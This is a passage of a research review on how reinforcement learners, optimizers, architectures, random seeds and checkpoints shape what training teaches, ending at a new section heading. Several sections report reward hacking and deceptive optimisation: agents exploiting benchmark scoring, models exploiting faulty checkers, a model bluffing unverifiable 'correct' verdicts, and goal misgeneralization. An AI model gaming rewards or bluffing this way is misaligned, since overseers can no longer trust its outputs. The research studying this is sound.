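Language models can now do the trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, compares methods that follow the same loop. A language model writes several rewards as code, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains an agent under each, an evaluator scores the agents, and the language model revises the best reward. None of the methods contains a theory of how the agent learns. In one run, the language model wrote eight plausible rewards for a simulated robot that had to press a button. The agent trained under the best reward succeeded 89 percent of the time, while the one trained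 under the worst never succeeded.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six published methods on 21 simulated robot tasks, with eight candidate rewards in each of five rounds for most methods. It also tests 30 refinements on a smaller set of tasks, and only four clearly helped. One was to keep the version of the agent that earned the most reward during training instead of the final version. The researchers then changed one refinement at a time on four tasks and stopped after 24 attempts. The resulting method and a close variant took the top two places over all 21 tasks, and kept them when the researchers left out every task used in development. So people can improve the search for rewards by trial and error.

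The search seems to work without rediscovering the benchmark's own reward. On ten robot-arm tasks, the rewards from three of the methods started about 0.2 away from that reward, on a scale where 0 means two rewards have the same optimal policies and random rewards average 0.65. This distance rose slightly over five rounds and had almost no correlation with the agents' performance. One would expect this if many different rewards can train a given agent well and the search only has to find one of them.

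How much the choice of reward matters also depends on how strong the learner is. The researchers used a modest version of PPO for the robot arm because a stronger learner solves several of the tasks under almost any reasonable reward. They used only one training algorithm for each group of tasks, so they didn't test whether the rewards they found would work for other learners.

High scores often came with strange behaviour. Two of the researchers watched recordings of the agents and rated how natural their movements were. Of 67 policies trained to make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl, 9 earned at least three quarters of the available score, and the raters found all 9 unnatural. Some flailed wildly. On another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

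The learner probably did not cause the odd walking. The researchers wrote two fixed programs that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these scored about as high as the trained agents. The benchmark's scoring allowed this behaviour, so knowing more about PPO would not have prevented it. The human study was small, but 70 of the raters' 73 naturalness ratings for the humanoid were zero.

### Random rewards and language models

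The starting model matters even more in reinforcement learning on language models, which have already learned a great deal before this training begins. In a common version, a program checks the final answer to a maths problem and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm GRPO samples a group of responses to the same problem, then makes responses with rewards above the group average more likely and those with rewards below it less likely.

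*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the checker with random rewards. Alibaba's maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2 models or made them worse. Qwen's gains also largely disappeared on a newer competition, AIME 2025.

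Some of the reported gain may come from how researchers measured the starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several reinforcement learning studies, including this one, understate how well the original model does with an ordinary prompt. But an understated starting score would inflate the gains from random and correct rewards equally, so it cannot explain why the two gains are so close.

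Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right. If four of eight responses receive a reward of 1 by chance, GRPO reinforces those four and suppresses the others, and a correct response is equally likely to be in either group. On average these updates should cancel out, and researchers have proposed several reasons why they don't.

One proposed reason is clipping, a safety limit in GRPO that typically stops an update from raising a token's probability above about 1.2 times its old value. A token with probability 0.5 can gain 0.1, while a token with probability 0.01 can gain only 0.002. *Spurious Rewards* argues that this asymmetry strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, which for Qwen includes reasoning by writing code. The newsletter Interconnects, in *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, reports that spurious rewards raised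 the share of responses with code from about 65 percent to over 90 percent, and that this share correlated with accuracy. A model with less useful habits would gain nothing from this effect.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, derived limits on the size of the clipping effect and concluded that it gives no meaningful learning signal. Clipping does make the model's responses less varied, but they found that this alone doesn't improve accuracy. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another Alibaba model. They attribute the gains to the strength of the starting model, because random rewards do less damage to a stronger model. If a coin flip decides whether each response is rewarded, a model with 7 right answers out of 8 has an average of 0.5 wrong answers rewarded, while a model with 2 right out of 8 has an average of 3.

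Contamination is another possible explanation, since Qwen may have seen the test problems in pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this with random rewards and with rewards that paid only for wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report its main results, which are that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems from the first 60 percent of each, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, and that only correct rewards gave stable gains on a clean set of problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also identifies layers of the network that it associates with recalling memorized answers. But it counts as leaked every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, so it assumes part of what it sets out to show.

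Contamination very likely contributed to Qwen's result on MATH-500. It cannot be the whole explanation, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems.

### The same responses and rewards, two learners

Mao and colleagues also ran the most direct test of whether the learner matters. They compared two versions of OLMo-2-7B, an open model whose developers released copies saved throughout training. The first was saved at the end of pretraining, and the second after 5 billion more tokens of mid-training, a stage that uses a smaller and more selective mix of data.

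Each version wrote a set of responses, and Mao and colleagues assigned random rewards to them. They then trained both versions on each set. In every pair of runs, the two learners received the same responses and rewards, and the small set of added weights being trained started from the same values. They ran each combination 16 times.

| Source of the responses | Learner | Starting accuracy | Mean gain (points) | Final accuracy of the best run |
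|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more on average from both sets of responses, but the best runs were not typical. On the earlier version's responses, the later version's 16 runs gained about 72 points in total. The run that reached 80 percent gained 66.5 of those, and the other 15 averaged less than half a point each. The contrast between 2.9 and 13.7 points is better evidence, because the later version would still have gained almost 12 points on average without its best run.

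Chen and colleagues' account cannot explain this contrast by itself, since both learners had the same number of wrong responses rewarded by chance. Something about the later version made it respond more strongly to the same updates. Mao and colleagues attribute this to dormant capability, meaning skills that a model has but doesn't yet use reliably. The term describes the result more than it explains it, because the evidence for the dormant skill is mostly that training brought it out. Mao and colleagues allow that the model may just have learned to answer more consistently.

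Another test used random tokens in place of the maths questions. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, no run ever exceeded 23 percent. Random rewards seem to help only when the prompt brings out behaviour relevant to the task.

The effect of correct rewards also depends on the learner. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, OLMo-2 gained only 0.4 points on average from correct rewards on the arithmetic problems. When applied after pretraining finished, the same rewards added 79.5 points. The model's accuracy before the rewards poorly predicted its gain. Two versions that started at 3.5 percent reached 8.5 and 55 percent in their best runs.

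The response to random rewards was much less stable. The first version from mid-training gained 26.8 points on average, mostly from four of its eight runs. That was the largest average gain among twelve versions from mid-training. Only three averaged gains above 10 points, and the worst lost 11.8. A small difference in the starting model could therefore determine whether a random reward helped or did harm.

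Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of Qwen's gains an open question because the competing studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models. They also point out that 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used Qwen. Much of a reward's apparent success in this literature may therefore be specific to Qwen models.

### Predicting what a reward will teach

It might be possible to predict what a reward will do by measuring the starting model. The simplest measurement is how often the base model already produces the desired behaviour, which *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) links to success. GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses that all receive the same reward. With groups of eight, behaviour that occurs 10 percent of the time appears in 57 percent of groups, while behaviour that occurs 0.1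 percent of the time appears in fewer than 1 percent.

Researchers can also use the starting model to predict which of two cues the trained model will rely on. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue film reviews in a positive or negative tone. In one task the right tone depended on whether the review's rating was above 6 out of 10, but the word "review" appeared in every prompt with a rating above 6 and in no others. The model could therefore earn the same reward by using either cue.

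Before training, Cruz and colleagues measured how easily a simple classifier could detect each cue from the model's internal activity. The easier the intended cue was to detect relative to the misleading one, the more the trained model tended to rely on it. The measurement also indicated what share of the training examples had to show the misleading cue without the intended one before the model learned to ignore the misleading cue. That share was 1, 5 and 50 percent in three tasks with progressively harder cues. These results exclude runs that failed to learn the basic task, and each task had only two competing cues.

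Similar measurements can help predict whether a model will exploit a faulty checker. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with checkers that made deliberate mistakes. Accuracy fell from 85.6 to 0.6 percent when the checker wrongly accepted responses containing the trigger word "python", but only to 64.3 percent when it wrongly accepted responses opening with "Certainly". The checker's overall error rate did not predict such differences. According to Gupta and Joshi, the damage depended on how often the model used the trigger before training multiplied by how much reward the trigger added.

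Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, make the most precise predictions. They consider a model that must judge whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, and a checker can test that input. No test can confirm the answer "correct", so the model is rewarded for it without proof. Answering "correct" on a buggy program is therefore a bluff, and it always earns a reward of b. An honest attempt earns r only if its input makes the program fail, which happens with probability p.

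The bluff earns b and the attempt earns pr on average. In any group that contains both, GRPO favours honesty if pr is greater than b and bluffing if it is less. The designer chooses r and b, and can measure p by sampling the model before training. Favouring honesty requires r to be at least 1.30 times b for a model with p = 0.77, and at least 1.52 times b for a model with p = 0.66.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule in seven settings. Four used logic puzzles that required proofs two or three steps deep, and some of the models in these were first trained to raise their p. Two used code. In the seventh, a model could answer a maths problem or say "I don't know". They counted a run as collapsed if, by the end of it, the model gave the honest verdict at most 20 percent of the time, and as surviving if it did so at least 60 percent of the time.

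| Setting | p before training | pr/b at which all runs collapsed | pr/b at which all runs survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, depth 2 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Logic, depth 2, after extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, depth 3 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Logic, depth 3, after extra training | 0.77 | None | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
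| Maths with "I don't know" | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with pr/b above 1 collapsed in any setting. The same reward had different effects on the two depth-3 models. With r set to 1.39 times b, the original model has a pr/b of 0.92, and none of its three runs survived. After the extra training, its pr/b is 1.07 under the same reward, and all three runs survived. However, the extra training had also taught the model to recognize when the unproven answer is right, in addition to raising p.

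Runs slightly below the threshold of 1 can survive because the model gets better at honest attempts during training. The race in the paper's title is between this improvement and the model's drift away from making honest attempts. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the model's original success rate. The expected reward was the same at the start, but improving no longer raised it. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed, while five of the runs with a checker survived and two ended in between.

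They also fitted a model of this race and recorded a forecast before running the depth-3 model at 0.92. The forecast was that each run with a checker had a 4 to 13 percent chance of recovering and that every lottery run would collapse. No run with a checker recovered, and every lottery run collapsed.

The rule leaves out what the model learns from correct programs. Early in training, learning from these programs also makes the model more likely to call buggy ones correct, so a run just above the threshold can become less honest before it recovers. Too large a reward for honesty can make the model call correct programs buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that this would begin at a pr/b of about 2.2, based on measurements of how strongly updates on one group of programs affect the other. Both code models still recognized nearly 80 percent of correct programs at a pr/b of 2, but only 45 and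 52 percent at 3.

The threshold also depends on the training algorithm. Bottman and Oblomkov used a version of GRPO that only subtracts the group's average reward, while the standard version also divides by the spread of rewards. They calculate that dividing by the spread would lower the required r for the depth-2 model from 1.30 times b to b. A designer who had measured p perfectly but misunderstood this step could still set the reward at the wrong value.

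The experiments used small models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters for at most 200 training steps, and many of the ratios in the table come from one or two runs. Very close to the threshold, the method can forecast only the odds of each outcome. Two runs of the depth-2 model at a pr/b of 0.93 differed only in their random seed and looked alike for the first 30 steps, but one ended up honest and the other did not.

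## How architecture, optimizer and random seed change what is learned

Bottman and Oblomkov's two runs that differed only in their seed are an extreme case of an effect that other researchers have measured more systematically. They hold the training signal fixed and change one part of the learner at a time to see how much of the behaviour comes from the architecture, the optimizer or chance. The clearest experiments use a signal that fits two rules equally well, because then only the learner determines which rule is learned.

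### Architecture

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization*, trained small networks to classify strings of brackets as "true" or "false". True strings, such as (()), had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and every bracket opened before it closed. False strings, such as (((), had unequal numbers. A network could therefore get every training string right either by comparing the numbers of opening and closing brackets or by checking that the brackets nest properly. The two rules give different answers only for strings like ))((, which have equal numbers of each bracket but in the wrong order, and the training data contained no such strings.

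When trained on this task, LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory, consistently learned the nesting rule. Transformers, the type used in modern language models, learned different rules depending on their settings and random seed.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) is a longer study of the same 270 transformers. Each had one, two or three layers, with two or four attention heads per layer to select which earlier symbols to use. The researchers also used one of three strengths of weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero during training. For each combination, they trained 15 models with different starting weights and data orders. All 270 reached at least 99 percent accuracy on ordinary held-out strings. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and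 closing brackets in the wrong order. A model that checks nesting calls all of these false and scores 100 percent, while a model that only counts brackets scores 0.

| Transformer layers | Models | Scored 0% (pure counting) | Scored 90% or more (close to nesting) | In between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 | 75 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 | 72 |

Every LSTM scored above 60 percent. The LSTMs were also larger, with about 250,000 weights compared with 53,000 to 153,000 for the transformers, so size may explain part of the difference. But size alone doesn't explain the pattern among the transformers, where two-layer models leaned more toward nesting than three-layer ones.

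The number of attention heads had no detectable effect. Weight decay had a large effect, but its direction depended on depth. It pushed two-layer models toward nesting and the others toward counting. All 60 one-layer models with weight decay learned to count. Of the 30 without it, 18 followed a third rule on the test strings, answering "true" if the first bracket was an opening one. This rule gets half of the false training strings wrong, so these models cannot have been using it on ordinary data. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training, and that the models had learned to suppress it only on the kinds of string they were trained on.

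A reward can fit two goals equally well. In the video game CoinRun, an agent got a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level during training. When Langosco, Koch and colleagues moved the coin in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. Running right and getting the coin had earned the same reward throughout training, so the agent could not have learned from the reward which one the designers wanted.

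### Optimizer

Pascanu and colleagues argue that optimizers affect more than the speed of training. Their argument depends on the shape of the loss, the error that training reduces. If the loss is a bowl with a single lowest point, every optimizer that converges ends there, so only the time taken can differ. But a neural network's loss has many low regions. Early in training, the weights can jump from one region to another, and different optimizers take different routes. The architecture determines what a network could represent, and the optimizer therefore narrows this to what training is likely to reach.

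Pascanu and colleagues ran small experiments. In one, a network with a single hidden layer learned to recognise handwritten digits under three scramblings of the pixels, one after another. They compared three optimizers, which were stochastic gradient descent (SGD, gradient descent on random batches of data), AdamW (a version of Adam with weight decay) and Shampoo, which also takes into account how changing one weight alters the gradients of others. In each of ten trials, all three started from the same weights. The networks trained with Shampoo forgot the least about earlier scramblings, and their internal activity took up fewer dimensions.

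In another experiment, a network learned the digits in pairs, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. With Adam it ended up accurate only on the last pair, but with Shampoo it still recognised some of the earlier digits. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not help.

Designers can also build an optimizer to favour a particular kind of solution. Pascanu and colleagues consider multiplying each weight's step by a power of the weight's size. If the power is 1, a weight of 0.01 moves a hundredth as far as a weight of 1 with the same gradient. Small weights then tend to stay close to zero, and the designer can delete many of them afterwards with little harm, but training is slower and more delicate. The researchers describe such cases as closer to thought experiments than to a method, and concede that rewriting the model's formula could produce the same bias.

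The optimizer can also affect which of two cues a model relies on. *To Use or not to Use Muon* added a single bright pixel to images of handwritten digits, in a position that depended on the digit, so both the shape and the pixel revealed the label. When the two conflicted in a later test, a network trained with SGD relied more on the shape, and one trained with Muon relied more on the pixel. But the effect also depended on the data, since Muon became the better choice for learning the shape when the pixel was bright enough.

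A second task tested whether a network would discover that several problems were the same. The network had to map four numbers to four outputs, with seven ways of encoding the input and seven separate output channels. It trained on only 14 of the 49 combinations of encoding and channel. With SGD, it also got the other 35 right, while with a simplified form of Muon it fitted the training data just as well but did poorly on those 35.

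Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) judge Muon more favourably in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*. They trained image classifiers and language models of up to 354 million parameters. The models trained with Muon performed better on corrupted images and text than those trained with Adam, and adapted better to new tasks. SGD also did worse than Muon on images, and they left it out of the language comparison because it trains language models poorly. Each optimizer had the same training budget, so some of Muon's advantage may come from faster training.

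These findings are compatible, since resisting noise and finding structure shared between tasks are different abilities. But the findings make it hard to call any optimizer's bias good or bad in general. To judge a bias, a designer would have to know which inputs the model will receive and which cues are strong in the training data.

Theory gives some idea of how the solutions found by AdamW and Muon differ. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, build on proofs that if AdamW converges with weight decay λ, no weight ends up larger than 1/λ. For Muon, the limit of 1/λ applies instead to the largest singular value of each weight matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any input. A 100-by-100 matrix in which every entry is 1/λ satisfies AdamW's limit, but its largest singular value is 100/λ, 100 times Muon's limit. Zhang and colleagues also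 trained versions of GPT-2 and found that the singular values of AdamW's matrices included outliers, while those of Muon's were more concentrated.

Apparent optimizer effects can come from the learning rate instead. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) tested whether fine-tuning works best with the optimizer used in pretraining. The advantage of matching optimizers disappeared after accounting for the learning rate, but matching still reduced how much the model forgot of its pretraining data. So the optimizer can affect what models keep from pretraining even when they score equally on the new task.

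### Random seed

In 2020, McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned Google's early language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model judges whether the first sentence implies the second. The runs differed only in the order of the data and the starting weights of the final layer. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes how the models had nearly identical scores on MNLI but very different ones on HANS, a test set designed to catch shortcuts, such as assuming that "The dog scared the cat" implies "The dog was scared by the cat" because the sentences share most of their words. Some models used grammar to avoid this mistake, and others failed badly. Also in 2020, D'Amour and colleagues reported similar differences between seeds in image, medical and language models.

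In the bracket experiment, changing only the random starting weights or only the random data order could move a transformer's score on the test strings by more than 90 points. Li and colleagues found that the two mattered about equally.

With a hundred or more runs, researchers can also see the distribution of outcomes. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to count from one number to another and to add, then tested them on longer problems than any in training. The counting models were trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested on sequences of 60. At each network size, the researchers trained 250 models to count and 200 to add. At many sizes the scores were bimodal, falling into a high group and a low group with few in between, so the average score describes almost none of the models.

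A bimodal distribution can also make gradual progress look sudden. Suppose a skill appears in 40 percent of runs at one network size and 60 percent at the next. The most likely result switches from failure to success, although the success rate rose only 20 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues argue that this explains some of the abrupt gains researchers have reported as models grow. It may also explain some declines. In the counting task, making the network wider lowered the share of successful runs over part of the range, while the successful runs kept improving.

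They saw a similar pattern in a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Pretraining it many times would have taken too much compute, so they reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values and trained it further on a mix of news and multiple-choice questions, with 20 seeds for each mix. When the questions made up 5 percent of the data, most runs scored close to zero because they never learned to answer in the right format. At 10 percent the runs split into two groups, and above 20 percent all of them beat random guessing. With the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B, 10 percent was enough for every seed. But they also trained that model for five passes over the data instead of two, so its size may not be the only reason.

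A designer who can add more of the right data may therefore not need to know about the seed, but data does not always have this effect. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) studied models that could learn either a rule based on grammar or one based on word order. Training loss and accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence were stable for every seed. With some seeds, though, accuracy on new kinds of sentence kept swinging during training, whatever the mix of data. It settled only in runs where the model came to use one of the two rules consistently.

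### Linear mode connectivity and longer pretraining

One way to compare two trained networks is to mix their weights. If the networks have weights θ_A and θ_B, the mixtures

θ(α) = α·θ_A + (1 − α)·θ_B, with α between 0 and 1,

form a straight line between them. The networks are linearly mode connected if the loss doesn't rise anywhere along this line. If it does, a loss barrier separates them.

A network with two weights shows how a barrier can arise. Suppose it outputs w1·w2·x and should output 1 when x is 1. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both fit perfectly, but halfway between them, at (0, 0), the output is 0 and the squared error ½(0 − 1)² is 0.5. The two solutions give the same output for every input, so a barrier doesn't prove that two networks behave differently. Large networks have many such duplicates, because swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the weights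 but not the output. A curved path can often avoid the barrier. Zhang and colleagues found such paths between GPT-2 models trained with AdamW and with Muon.

In BERT, the barriers did coincide with differences in behaviour. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) measured the barriers between the MNLI models of McCoy and colleagues. The models fell into two clusters, with low barriers within each and high barriers between them. Models in the larger cluster were sensitive to sentence structure, while those in the smaller one mostly treated a sentence as an unordered set of words. The paper also found similar clusters in two other tasks, recognising paraphrases and judging grammar.

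They also followed runs over time on the paraphrase task. Those near the edge of the cluster of models that relied on shortcuts could still drift out of it, but those near its centre became more firmly part of it as training went on. More training would therefore not have corrected the models near the centre, but a designer might be able to spot a bad run early.

Researchers call training path dependent if incidental details such as data order change the kind of model it produces. *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that longer pretraining makes fine-tuning less path dependent. It mainly compares BERT with RoBERTa, a similar model pretrained for much longer on more data. The post suggests that in a thoroughly pretrained model, one set of features is clearly the most useful for a new task, so every fine-tuning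 run uses it. If so, developers could make fine-tuning more predictable by pretraining for longer, although the post notes that all runs might then follow the same bad path.

The evidence for this is limited. The post cites an appendix in which Juneja and colleagues tested RoBERTa, and takes it to show that the RoBERTa runs were not linearly disconnected as many of the BERT runs were. It also cites a study in which fine-tuning was more likely to produce linearly connected models if it started from a later stage of RoBERTa's pretraining, but that study trained only one pair of models for each experiment. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) measured how well fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa models do on HANS:

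| Model | Parameters | Training program | MNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy | Standard deviation on HANS | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 340 million | Standard | 85.9% | 72.0% | 2.0 | 3 |
| BERT-large | 340 million | Custom | 86.5% | 77.8% | 2.4 | 3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | Standard | 87.5% | 73.1% | 1.1 | 3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | Custom | 87.5% | 77.7% | 1.7 | 10 |
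| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | Standard | 90.3% | 80.0% | 0.6 | 3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | Custom | 90.0% | 82.1% | 1.0 | 3 |

RoBERTa-base did as well on HANS as a BERT model almost three times its size, and the RoBERTa models varied less between seeds. The standard deviations are rough because most rows of the table have three runs. Switching RoBERTa-base from one training program to the other, with the same pretraining, left its MNLI score unchanged but moved its HANS score by 4.6 points, more than switching seeds did.

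### Evidence that networks converge

Other studies suggest that the choice of learner matters less than these experiments imply. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs of the Pythia language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on standard tests varied little between seeds. The only two outliers were runs at the largest size that had sudden spikes in their training loss. The models also learned grammar, word meaning and other linguistic information on much the same schedule.

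Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used half of these runs to measure how similar the models' predictions were. For each position in a text, they compared the probabilities that two seeds gave to every possible next token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(s)·log(p(s)/q(s)), summed over all tokens s.

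It is 0 if the two models give the same probabilities and grows as they disagree. The results showed four phases.

| Training steps | Similarity between seeds | What the models were learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost unchanged | Nearly nothing; every token was about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | How common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | How to use the context |
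| After 2,000 | Rises slowly in larger models | How to use earlier parts of the text as examples |

The models kept improving during the third phase even as their predictions became less alike. This can happen because models can be partly right in different ways. Suppose the vocabulary has ten words, but only two of them can come next, with equal chances. At first, two models both give every word a probability of 10 percent. Later, one gives the two possible words 70 and 20 percent, and the other gives them 20 and 70 percent. Both now predict much better, but they no longer agree.

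In the last phase, larger models became similar to each other faster. The smallest models ended training about as different from each other as they had started. On rare tokens, the models' predictions were less alike at the end of training than before it. Fehlauer and colleagues found that predictions were more alike on function words such as "the" than on nouns and verbs. If the trend continues beyond 410 million parameters, the seed would matter less for the predictions of today's much larger models, but the researchers did not test this.

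The internal workings of different networks may also become more alike. Fehlauer and colleagues cite a stronger claim, made by Huh and colleagues in 2024, that models converge on a shared way of representing the world, even if some learn from text and others from images. *Logic Before Language* (2026) compared the layers within each model and found almost the same pattern of similarities for three seeds, with a correlation above 0.99. But the runs took most of their starting weights from earlier training, so they already had a lot in common. Similar patterns between layers also don't guarantee similar answers.

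Data may matter more than architecture for ordinary performance. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, found that the pretraining data largely determined how a language model's loss on one dataset related to its loss on another. Even switching from transformers to a quite different architecture generally changed this relationship little. This helps a designer forecast average performance, but it helps less with inputs on which the data leave the model's behavior open, like the out-of-order brackets.

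### Stable averages and unstable behaviour

An average score can be stable across models that have little in common. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and have an independent 60 percent chance of getting each one right. Their scores will usually be within about three points of 60 percent. But they will both be right on only about 36 percent of the questions and both wrong on about 16 percent. On the remaining 48 percent, one will be right and the other wrong.

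Real models trained on the same data agree more than this, but less than their scores suggest. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on individual answers with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. κ peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. If the models spread their answers evenly over four options, a κ of 0.5 means two models trained with different seeds give the same answer 62.5 percent of the time.

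The effect of a change to training can also vary with the random seed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether a 3-billion-parameter model benefits from training on an artificial bracket language before training on text. Across three seeds, this raised the average score by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, but the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. A researcher with only one seed could have concluded either that the brackets help with grammar or that they hurt.

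Fine-tuning can be noisier still. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe, changing only the seed. The scores varied about twice as much as one would expect from the limited number of test questions. Its earlier comparisons between recipes had not allowed for variation between runs, and some of the differences it had attributed to the recipes were too small to distinguish from chance.

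Out-of-distribution behaviour can vary even more. As in the linear example, rules that agree on every kind of input in the training data have the same error on that data, so further training on similar data may never distinguish between them. This is why all the bracket models scored at least 99 percent on ordinary strings but anywhere from 0 to 100 percent on the others.

A model's accuracy on familiar data is still often a useful guide to its accuracy on unfamiliar data. Studies that compare many models find that the two usually rise together. But in 2023, Teney, Lin and colleagues showed that on several real datasets, one can fall as the other rises, so choosing the model that scores best on familiar data can mean choosing a worse one for new conditions.

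Measurements on familiar data can sometimes reveal more than accuracy does. In the bracket experiment, some attention heads singled out the places where a string broke the nesting rule. Li and colleagues looked for these heads using only ordinary strings. Among the two- and three-layer models, 96 percent of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings, but the method missed about a third of the models that did. Removing some of these heads made a model follow the rule more closely, so a head could be a good sign that a model followed the rule without helping it do so. Juneja and colleagues could predict much of a BERT model's reliance on shortcuts from the loss barriers on ordinary MNLI data. Methods like these let a designer inspect a trained model instead of predicting what training will produce, but both teams had many models to compare and already knew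 which rules to look for.

### Checkpoints that switch between ways of generalizing

The same run can also produce different behaviour depending on when it stops. In May 2026, Wen, Wu and colleagues' *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* tested saved copies, or checkpoints, of four open language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In one test, the prompt gave a few arithmetic problems whose correct answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. The correct answer is 8, but continuing the pattern gives 4. OLMo3 32B got 81 percent of such questions right after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, none after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion.

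Wen and colleagues call this mode-hopping. They also found it in several other tests, including some where the model could give either a common misconception or the truth, and some where it could give either an intuitive wrong answer or a reasoned one. Mode-hopping also affected how strongly models developed emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow, flawed task. Scores on ordinary benchmarks rose smoothly throughout.

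The switching doesn't seem to be measurement noise. It also appeared when the researchers compared the probabilities of the two answers instead of counting correct ones. A single further training step barely changed a checkpoint's behaviour, even with a large learning rate, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove them. The models had also trained on 9 to 90 times the amount of data usually considered most efficient for their size, which counts against the idea that long pretraining alone makes a model's way of generalizing stable.

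They propose that general and shallow solutions compete for limited room in the network, and that the most recent data determine which one wins. In a small trial, they took pretraining data from periods when the model had moved toward pattern-matching or toward real subtraction, then continued training on one kind or the other. This stabilised the behaviour in the expected direction. The result suggests that recent data matter, but the trial covered only the subtraction test and one model.

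Few checkpoints generalize consistently well or consistently poorly. Results on two sets of film reviews had a correlation of only 0.43, and results on sentiment and topic tasks were almost uncorrelated. But one checkpoint, at 4.5 trillion tokens, did well on most of the tests, and another, at 4.9 trillion, did poorly. After the same fine-tuning on maths, the earlier checkpoint did much better on science questions, and after general fine-tuning it was also harder to trick into harmful answers. It also beat the final pretrained model. Two teams that fine-tuned these two checkpoints on the same data would therefore get different results, and the usual benchmarks would not have predicted the difference.

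Predicting these differences from theory proved difficult. Wen and colleagues tested several measures of how complex a model's solution is, on the common assumption that simpler solutions generalize better. For each measure, they picked the layer where it correlated best with generalization. The average correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.54, compared with 0.4 for random numbers put through the same selection.

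## Why narrow fine-tuning spreads in some models and not in others

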